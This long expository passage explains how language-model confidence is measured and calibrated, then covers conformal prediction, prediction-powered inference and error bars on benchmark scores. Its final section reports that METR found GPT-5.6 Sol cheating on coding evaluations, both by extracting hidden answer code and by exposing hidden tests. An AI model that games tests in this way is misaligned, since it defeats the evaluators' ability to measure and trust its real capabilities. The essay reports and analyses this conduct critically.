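One method is to ask the model whether an answer is true. The user puts the question and the answer into a new prompt and reads the probability of the token "True". This turns an open question into one with two possible responses, which avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways, but it requires token probabilities and one extra run of the model. A user can also ask a different model to judge the answer.

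The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. This works with any model, needs only one response, and is the method most benchmarks use. But the percentage is itself generated text, and ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ConfidenceBench* that it may partly reflect how a model follows instructions or how the prompt is phrased.

Measuring confidence by agreement among samples also works with any model. The user asks the same question ten times and counts how many responses match the original answer or do not contradict it. This takes more computation, and software has to decide whether two differently worded responses match.

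Semantic entropy combines sampling with a measure of spread. Farquhar and colleagues made it widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Software puts two responses in the same group if each implies the other. If the groups contain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the responses, the semantic entropy is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose ten responses about the eighteenth-century official fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80 nats. It would be 0 if all ten gave the same date and 2.30 if all ten gave different ones. Without the grouping, ten different wordings of one date would also give 2.30.

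Semantic entropy does not detect an error that the model repeats consistently. All ten responses may give the same wrong date, just as the members of an ensemble may share an error, and the entropy is then 0, as it would be for a well-known fact. Other measures of agreement also miss such errors because they capture consistency rather than accuracy.

A linear probe may do better here because it does not rely on the responses alone. Researchers fit it on questions with known answers to predict from the network's activations whether a response is right. This requires access to the network and labelled answers, and the probe may not work on other kinds of questions.

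Most of these scores need conversion before they can be read as probabilities. An entropy of 0.80 is not a percentage, and agreement among seven of ten responses does not mean a 70% chance of being right. An analyst can use questions with known answers to measure how often the model is right when the entropy is around 0.80, then use that frequency as the model's confidence.

In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), Ou, Liang and colleagues compared 21 methods on general knowledge, school mathematics and programming, using Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 models. The ranking of the methods changed with the task and with whether the model wrote out its reasoning. Two methods based on agreement among sampled responses did best overall. One of them, Deg, is essentially the average disagreement between pairs of responses. If ten responses fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, and responses in different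 groups count as completely different, Deg is 1 − (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.46.

### What post-training does to calibration

Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that newer image-recognition networks were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw output scores by a single fitted constant, removed most of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large language models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and that they could evaluate their own answers by estimating the probability that each was true.

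OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model's calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pre-training tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a network gave some group of statements too much probability overall, reducing all of those probabilities by the same factor would lower the training loss. Training should therefore make this adjustment if the network is flexible enough to allow it.

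Post-training can make a network's token probabilities less well calibrated. Suppose a pre-trained network gives one date a probability of 40% and two others 30% each, and these figures match the chance that each date is right. Drawing a date at random with these probabilities gives the right one 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), while always choosing the most probable date gives it 40% of the time. If developers reward only right answers, training will push that date's probability towards 100%, although it is still right only 40% of the time. The token probabilities then no longer measure confidence, but other parts of the network may still contain information about it.

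### How well calibrated are recent models?

In ConfidenceBench, 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts a model could hardly have learned, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each question had four options, so guessing at random and always stating 25% would give an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875.

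Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. The standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.117, and a version that used less reasoning scored 0.141. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367, so newer models are not necessarily better calibrated than older ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

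The human volunteer's confidence did more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's to separate right answers from wrong ones, which their scores alone don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 in the same way. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, is not the best calibrated, but its score and Claude Opus 4.6's are the same to three decimal places.

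The strong models were underconfident on questions whose answers a model could hardly know. They stated about 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that. Low confidence is appropriate on such questions, but they are easy to recognize. It is harder for a model to give low confidence to a wrong answer on an ordinary question.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests models on an ordinary task, answering questions from documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. When the evidence was easy to find, its 123 answers in that range averaged 98.5% confidence, but only 82.9% were right. When the evidence was buried, its 118 answers in that range averaged 98.4% confidence, and 81.4% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident in the harder one. It also used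 a wider range of confidence levels. GPT-5.6 Sol would need to do the same before its confidence could help a user decide which answers to check.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of models filling gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had an ECE of 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13, while Gemini 3 had 0.27 despite being the second-best model at the task. For someone who plans to accept the most confident answers without checking them, the calibration error at the highest confidence level matters most. At that level, GPT-5.2 had an error of 0.008 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.05, but Gemini 3.1 had 0.12, and most other models were severely overconfident.

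### Forecasts about unsolved problems

The largest miscalibration appeared in a test of whether a model can predict its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The model stated a probability for each problem and then spent about three weeks attempting them. The researchers excluded problems that already had solutions or lacked a clear or faithful statement, which left 87.

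The model's average forecast of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. Its expected calibration error was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time, or the 0.09 by stating the true rate of 10.3%. The researchers found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a nearly finished proof.

The forecasts still helped to rank the problems. The model solved three of the 61 problems that it rated below 70%, and six of the other 26. The AUROC was 0.714, so a problem it solved usually had a higher forecast than one it failed to solve. But this figure has a standard error of about 0.1 because the model solved only nine problems, and at least five of those belonged to two groups of related problems. The evidence for good ranking is therefore much weaker than the evidence for overconfidence.

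The model chose the problems itself, so the experiment does not show how it would rate problems that someone else picked. It was still overconfident, because a calibrated forecaster's 60% forecasts should come true 60% of the time even if the forecaster selects only problems with forecasts above 50%. The problems were also unsolved and much harder than typical questions to a language model, so the result is a poor guide to the model's calibration on everyday questions.

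### What "probably" means to a model

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" track a model's internal confidence, even if the model uses them differently from people. For 13 models on 11 datasets, they measured each sentence's internal confidence by sampling more responses to the same question and finding the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then gave each phrase a value by averaging the internal confidence of the sentences containing it.

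Within one dataset, a phrase's average value predicted the internal confidence of new sentences fairly well, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the value from one dataset to another, the error rose for every model, from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5 but only from 0.08 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Different phrases also had similar values, which makes it hard to tell a cautious sentence from a very cautious one. Most models seemed to rank the phrases consistently across datasets, but often because sentences without a hedge ranked highest. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

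For most models, the internal confidence that went with a phrase tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. So "probably" may go with an internal confidence of 90% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, and a reader who has learned what it means in one subject may misread it in another. Internal confidence measures how consistent a model is with itself, so it is high even when the model keeps repeating an error. A phrase could therefore track internal confidence perfectly and still mislead readers about whether the answer is true.

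### Where in the network uncertainty is found

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, compare four places where a researcher can measure uncertainty. In order from the inside of the network outward, they are the outputs of individual components, the hidden state (the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, formed by adding up those outputs), the token probabilities, and the meanings of the sampled responses. Each depends on the one before it, and each step discards information. For example, grouping responses by meaning discards their wording.

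This matters most when a model repeats the same wrong answer. In one example with a small Qwen model, the sampled responses to a math question agreed on a wrong answer, so their semantic entropy was low, but the model's hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

To find out how much the inner levels add in general, Liang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an answer was right. They started with information about the meanings of 20 sampled responses and added the other levels one at a time. The AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of general knowledge questions and one multiple-choice test were:

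| Information available to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of the responses | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Also the hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Also individual components | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The hidden state added a little on the open questions and almost nothing on the multiple-choice test. For the other two models, all the inner levels together added only about 0.02 on the open questions. The hidden state helped most with confident errors, which sampling tends to miss.

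Each probe also had the information from the levels above it in the table, so the experiment does not show whether a probe on the hidden state alone could replace the 20 samples. The models are also small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and fairly old. The results still suggest that sampled responses contain most of the available information about whether an answer is right, and that researchers should not expect a probe to find much more.

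### Does right-or-wrong scoring reward guessing?

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pre-training makes such errors likely and that the usual way of scoring models preserves them.

Their account of pre-training compares generating a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a statement is true. A pre-trained model can perform the easier task if we count any statement above a certain probability as true. Kalai and colleagues prove that

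error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − (valid responses / wrong responses) − δ

The misjudgement rate is measured on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and δ measures miscalibration at the chosen threshold. Suppose every question asks for the birthday of someone absent from the training text. The model can then judge whether a date is right no better than chance, so the misjudgement rate is 0.5. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If δ is close to zero, the error rate must be over 99%.

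For a more realistic case, they use Alan Turing's method of estimating how much remains unseen from the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Calibration does not prevent these errors. A model that gives 365 dates equal probability may be perfectly calibrated, but almost every date it generates will be wrong.

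A model could avoid the errors by saying "I don't know", and post-training could teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues give the following reasons why it often does not:

1. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know".
2. Under this scoring, any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".
3. Developers train and select models to do well on these benchmarks.
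4. Post-training therefore favours guessing, even when the model has information about its own uncertainty.

They support the first premise with a survey of ten popular benchmarks, nine of which use right-or-wrong scoring. The second premise follows from arithmetic. Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions with high confidence, gets them all right, and responds "I don't know" to the other 30. Model B gives the same 70 answers but guesses on the other 30 and gets six right. B scores 76 to A's 70, but also makes 24 false statements.

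Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the instructions, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) With a threshold of 75%, A would still score 70 and B would score only 76 − 3 × 24, or 4. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, recommends scoring of this kind. In May 2026, *Nature* published a version of the paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

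The third premise is the least certain. Popular benchmarks influence developers, but the paper does not measure how much they affect post-training rewards, which companies rarely publish. Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical. The GPT-4 comparison shows that post-training can harm calibration, but it does not show that benchmark scoring is the cause.

Other explanations are compatible with the same evidence. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes one in which human feedback is responsible, because people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about guessing but adds that feedback can reward confident answers whether or not they are right. If such feedback is an important cause, changing the benchmarks will not be enough.

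Xu and others argued in 2024 that hallucinations are inevitable because no language model can agree with every computable truth on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do simple calculations, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would avoid false statements but answer very few questions. A useful model has to attempt questions whose answers are uncertain, so the practical issue is how well it can tell which ones to decline.

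Giving a model a search engine reduces errors but does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search fails. The ConfidenceBench results suggest, however, that a model can guess and also report its uncertainty. The best models had to choose an option even when they could not know the answer, but they stated low confidence when the prompt asked for a percentage. The argument about scoring applies mainly when the prompt does not ask for confidence, which is the usual case.

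### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also put the incentive into training itself. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a model should give an answer and a confidence p, and that training should reward it with

y − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is the usual point for a right answer minus the Brier score. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is q² − (p − q)². For any given answer, the model does best by stating p = q, which leaves q². Since q² rises with q, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

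In the example with three dates, the model should choose the date with a 40% chance of being right and state 40%, for an expected reward of 0.16. Stating 100% would lower the expected reward to −0.20. Under the usual reward, which counts only right answers, the stated confidence would not affect the reward.

This reward removes the reason to overstate confidence, but the model can learn to state q only if its activations contain enough information to estimate q. It may also end up calibrated on the training questions but not on others. And someone has to be able to check the answers, which is much easier for mathematics and dates than for medical advice or a summary of a long report.

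## Guarantees and error bars for a model treated as a black box

Most users of a commercial language model can see only its inputs and outputs. Statisticians can still test such a model on cases with known answers and work out a margin of error for new ones. Some of their methods give guarantees even if the model's stated confidence is badly calibrated.

### Su's argument for studying models from outside

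Su argues that this kind of study is often the only workable way to deal with language models. The argument, first published in May 2025 and revised in January 2026, has three premises:

1. A language model is a statistical model, because its abilities come from data and its output is random.
2. It will remain a black box, in the sense that nobody will be able to derive its behaviour from its parts.
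3. When people cannot derive a system's behaviour, they have to learn about it by modelling its inputs and outputs, which is a statistical task.

The first premise is fairly safe, although randomness matters less than Su suggests. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, points out that users can often remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but the model can still be wrong. To learn how often it is wrong, users still have to test it on a sample of questions. Repeated responses can also reveal patterns that no single response shows. Zheng (2026), in *Probing the Stochastic Machine*, describes a class exercise in which students repeatedly ask a language model for 30 random digits. Some digits, such as 7, come up too often, and the model tends to avoid repeats.

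Su gives three reasons for the second premise: the models are enormous, many different designs and training methods work well, and developers replace the best models too quickly for theory to keep up. The variety of designs is a weak reason, because it does not make any one design harder to understand. The other two are stronger, and the limited success of attribution graphs so far supports them. But Su only hypothesizes that the black box is permanent, and some of the opacity is a choice. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, observes that some of the statistical problems Su lists arise because companies keep their models and training data secret.

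Su supports the third premise by comparing language models to living things. Biologists rely on statistics more than physicists do because they know less about the underlying mechanisms. But biologists also look inside organisms, and researchers can do the same with open models. The bootstrap tests of circuits showed that statistics is useful there too, so the case for statistics does not depend on treating the model as a black box.

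### Recht's objection and Gelman's middle position

The computer scientist Ben Recht thinks that machine learning has little to gain from significance tests and error bars. In *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), he attacks the checklist that researchers must complete when submitting papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2021, the checklist had one line about error bars. By 2024, researchers also had to state which source of variation the error bars captured, how they had calculated them and what they had assumed. Recht concludes that statistics is "a bunch of arbitrary rules" for granting approval.

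*Metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht's follow-up, argues that nobody would have built anything if the field had listened to classical statistics, and that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. For example, if a benchmark's questions were in the training data, the score will be too high however many questions there are, and the error bar will not reflect this. Recht would rather researchers released their code, data and models so that others can try a method and judge for themselves.

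Gelman (2025), in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, agrees that the checklist is absurd but not that statistics consists of arbitrary rules. He thinks Su also exaggerates, because language models already work and so do not *need* new statistical foundations, though they would probably benefit from them. A commenter on the post, apparently Su, defends the word "need", arguing that a model has to be trustworthy to serve its purpose and that only statistical methods can establish this for a system with random output.

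Recht and Su are partly discussing different activities. A researcher can build a better model without knowing its error rate to within 5 points, but a hospital that plans to rely on the model needs to know roughly how often it will be wrong. Recht's own *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (2025) gives the hospital a reason to use statistics, arguing that statistical tests are valuable mainly as rules people agree on before they see the data. For example, American drug regulators conventionally ask for two randomized trials with significant results. Conformal prediction is also such a rule.

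### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a language model reads a patient's notes and gives a probability to each of several diagnoses. Conformal prediction converts these probabilities into a set of diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of such sets that contain the right answer. In the usual version, split conformal prediction, the analyst does the following:

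1. Collect n calibration cases that have known answers and played no part in training the model.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis, so a high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and use the kth smallest as the threshold, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

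With 99 calibration cases, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A patient whose four possible diagnoses have probabilities of 55%, 25%, 12% and 8% gets a set containing the first two.

To see why this works, suppose we knew the new patient's right diagnosis and could score it too, giving 100 scores in all. If the new patient is no different in kind from the others, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, and the set includes the right diagnosis.

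This proof does not require the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be correct. A poor model still gets 90% coverage, but with larger sets. If a model gave each of four diagnoses a probability of 25% for every patient, all the scores would be 0.75. Every set would then contain all four diagnoses, which would satisfy the guarantee but be useless for choosing between them.

The proof requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. The condition fails if the hospital calibrates the threshold in summer and uses it during a winter flu epidemic, or if the new patients come from a different clinic. Efron's random forest for prostate cancer did much worse on the men with the highest identification numbers, and a threshold set on the other men could have failed on them too. A company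 can also update its model without notice, and then the old scores no longer describe the model in use.

### What the guarantee averages over

Even if the cases are exchangeable, 90% is only an average over all patients. If coverage is 95% for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the rest, the overall figure is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The tenth of patients whose sets omit the correct diagnosis might be those with rare diseases, who most need a reliable answer. The hospital can calibrate separately for groups that it names in advance, but each group then needs its own labelled cases. With fewer than nine labelled cases in a group, the method can guarantee 90% coverage only by including every diagnosis in the set. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual patient and still give usefully small sets.

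The guarantee also averages over the calibration samples that the hospital might have drawn. Any particular set of 99 cases produces a threshold that is a little too strict or too lenient, so the true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. In *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*, Recht says the same of ordinary confidence intervals. An analyst can prove before the data arrive that the procedure will probably succeed, but nobody can check afterwards whether it did.

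Dobriban uses the same reasoning to decide when a model should refuse to answer because a risk score is too high. The threshold in the example guarantees that the model will refuse at most a chosen share of requests, such as 10%, but it does not limit how often the remaining answers are wrong.

### Removing doubtful claims from a text

A set of possible answers is impractical for a biography or an essay, because there are too many ways to write either. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, solve this by making the text less specific. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is compatible with any birthplace in the state, so it covers a whole set of more precise answers. Deleting the claim leaves the text compatible with any birthplace.

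In their method, GPT-4 writes a response and splits it into separate claims. It then writes five more responses to the same question and counts how many support each claim. People mark which claims in the calibration texts are true. Each text's score is the lowest cutoff that removes all its false claims when every claim with that much support or less is deleted. For example, if the best-supported false claim has the support of three extra responses, the score is three, and any true claims with support of three or less are deleted too. The threshold for new texts is again a quantile of these scores, and the proof is the same.

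Mohri and Hashimoto labelled responses to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. A response counted as correct only if it contained no false or unverifiable claims. The approximate results were:

| | Correct before | Correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25% | 80% | half |
| Questions put to Google (Natural Questions) | 75% | 90% | a quarter |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

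In one example, the method removed the date and place of birth and the award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept the account of his career. At the 80% target, most of the biographies lost about half of their claims, so the method was not simply deleting the hardest ones.

With so few texts, the results were imprecise. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly used half of each dataset for calibration and the other half for testing, the share of correct responses varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a model that makes fewer false claims should lose less of its text. The guarantee depends on the judgement of the people who label the claims, and it does not cover omissions, so an empty response always counts as correct.

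Deleting claims works less well for reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier ones. GPT-4 was asked to simplify i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It got the middle term wrong, so its answer of 3i was wrong. The filter kept the correct steps for the other two terms, which left only true statements but no solution. The filter could also keep a true conclusion and delete the step that justified it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

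Other researchers have tried to improve the guarantee itself. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) draw on their research on conditional guarantees, which are meant to hold for particular kinds of case and not just on average. Dobriban lists several variants from 2025. One rewrites an answer until it is suitably correct and specific, another adds "everything else" to the possible answers, and a third switches to a different model when the risk score is high. He notes that such methods are still mainly at the research stage and that mainstream products do not usually include them.

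### Prediction-powered inference

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about individual answers, but researchers often want to use a model's answers to estimate a quantity in the world, such as an average or a regression coefficient. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference for this purpose in *Science* in 2023. It combines many easily obtained predictions with a small number of reliable labels.

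Say the hospital wants to know what share of 10,000 discharge notes arrange a follow-up visit. A language model reads them all and answers yes for 62%. Staff then read a random sample of 200 notes and find 114 that arrange a visit, while the model answered yes for 124 of the same notes. It wrongly said yes 16 times and wrongly said no six times, so its figure for the sample is too high by ten notes, or 0.05. The corrected estimate is

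0.62 + (−0.05) = 0.57

or, in general, the average prediction over all the cases plus the average of (true answer − prediction) over the labelled ones. On average, the second term cancels the model's bias, whatever its cause.

The uncertainty has two sources. If N is the number of predictions and n the number of labels, the squared standard error is approximately

(variance of the predictions)/N + (variance of the model's errors)/n

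Here this is 0.236/10,000 + 0.1075/200, which gives a standard error of 0.024. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the method works best when the model's errors vary little. The table compares the result with some alternatives:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers alone | 0.62 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| 200 labels alone | 0.57 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Both combined | 0.57 | 0.52 to 0.62 |
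| Both combined, with a model that guesses at random | 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.67 |

The interval from the model's answers alone is the narrowest, but it is misleading because it leaves out the model's bias. Combining the labels with the model's answers gives about as much precision as 440 labels would. The last row assumes a model that also answers yes for 62% of notes but is wrong about 96 of the 200. The combined interval is still valid, but wider than the one from the labels alone. An analyst can avoid this loss of precision by multiplying all the predictions by whichever weight between 0 and 1 minimizes the standard error, where a weight of 0 means using only the labels.

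The method requires the labelled notes to be a random sample of those the hospital wants to describe. If staff label notes from only one ward, the correction measures the model's bias on that ward. But the method does not require anyone to understand the model, and it gives a language model a legitimate role in what Efron calls estimation.

### Error bars on benchmark scores

A benchmark score is an estimate too. If a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 80% plus or minus about 5.5 points. Halving that margin would take 800 questions.

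This calculation treats the questions as independent draws from a larger pool of similar ones. If they come in 40 groups of five, and the model always gets either all or none of a group right, there are only 40 independent observations, and the margin is 12 points.

A comparison between two models can have a smaller margin of error than either model's separate score. If a second model scores 84% on the same 200 questions, the two intervals overlap heavily. But suppose the models differ on only 12 questions, and the second model gets ten of those right while the first gets two. The difference is then 4 points, plus or minus 3.3. The margin is smaller because the 188 questions on which the models agree add almost nothing to the uncertainty.

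Recht asks in the title of his post what the standard error refers to, and the answer depends on what one wants to know. A model might have an 80% chance of getting each question right, or it might always get the same 160 right and the same 40 wrong. Asking every question ten times would reduce the margin to about 1.8 points in the first case. It would make no difference in the second, because all the uncertainty is about which questions the benchmark includes. If a user cares only about those 200 questions, the second model's score has no sampling error.

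Recht also objects to error bars on tiny benchmarks. One set of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 15 questions, and he says people should simply read the answers. A single correct solution can show, without an interval, that a model can solve a hard problem. But a score of 12 out of 15 is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%. A reader who wants to know which of two models is better needs that range and cannot get it from reading the answers.

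Recht's argument about systematic errors is stronger. Su also acknowledges these errors, comparing developers who optimize a model for particular benchmarks to scientists who try analyses until one is statistically significant.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

A test in June 2026 showed how much one scoring decision can matter. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

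METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR's estimates depended on how it treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
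|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much partly because they extend a curve beyond the task lengths tested. Suppose a model completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 60% of four-hour tasks. If its log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the length doubles, its success rate falls to 50% at about 14 hours. If a more generous rule raises the four-hour figure to 66%, the curve flattens and reaches 50% only at about 590 hours.

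The interval of 5 to 40 hours describes the uncertainty under one scoring rule but not the uncertainty about the rule itself, just as each team's interval in the immigration study left out the choices on which the 73 teams differed. More tasks would narrow the interval but would not settle whether an exploit should count as a success, which depends on what the estimate is for. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest work should count cheating as failure, although the model might have solved some of those tasks if cheating had been impossible. Discarding the cheating attempts does not avoid the problem, because it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, although the very wide interval at least signals that gap.

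METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. If the data were open, as Recht demands, outsiders could apply their own rule to every attempt and recalculate the horizon.
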